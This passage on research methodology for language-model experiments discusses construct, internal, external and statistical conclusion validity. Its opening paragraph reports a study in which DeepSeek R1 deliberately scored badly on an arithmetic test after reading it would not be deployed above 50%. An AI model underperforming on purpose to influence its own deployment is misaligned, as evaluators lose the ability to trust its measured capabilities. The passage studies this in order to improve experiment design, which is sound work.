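A change to the prompt may not do what the researcher intended, even with a good sample and the right combinations. Singh and colleagues studied an arithmetic test in which DeepSeek R1 read a document saying that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, and its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the user wanted it to fail. Adding a sentence saying that the test aimed to measure its maximum ability reduced the rate only to 34.9%, because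 the model often acknowledged the sentence but followed the document anyway. More thorough rewriting reduced the rate to 4.2%. A researcher who tried only the one sentence would have badly underestimated the role of confusion.

Lin classes this as a problem of construct validity, which concerns whether a manipulation represents the cause it is meant to test. Internal validity, one of three other kinds in the framework, is about whether something else changed at the same time. For instance, a model told to write about gardens may respond as if it were working for a gardening website, and stop writing disclaimers because such websites rarely have them. Stating the same setting in every prompt would reduce this risk.

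External validity is whether the result holds for other prompts, models and versions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. The disclaimer study should therefore include several wordings of each instruction and repeat the main tests on at least one unrelated model before making any general claim.

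The last kind, statistical conclusion validity, covers the clustering of rollouts and the number of tests. If a researcher runs eight independent tests at the 5% level and none of the effects is real, there is a 34% chance that at least one will look significant. Lin recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance, correcting for their number, and labelling everything else as exploratory. Here the main comparisons could be the gap with a fixed prompt and the gap after assignment. The researcher would write down the prompts, judge, cut-off, margin and treatment of refusals before the first rollout.

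Lin suggests giving the hidden cause a label tied to what the researcher measured, such as "self-referential response consistency" instead of "selfhood". By the same rule, "opens with a first-person reflection" is a better label than "reflective disposition" until the opening has predicted other behaviours and steering has changed them together.
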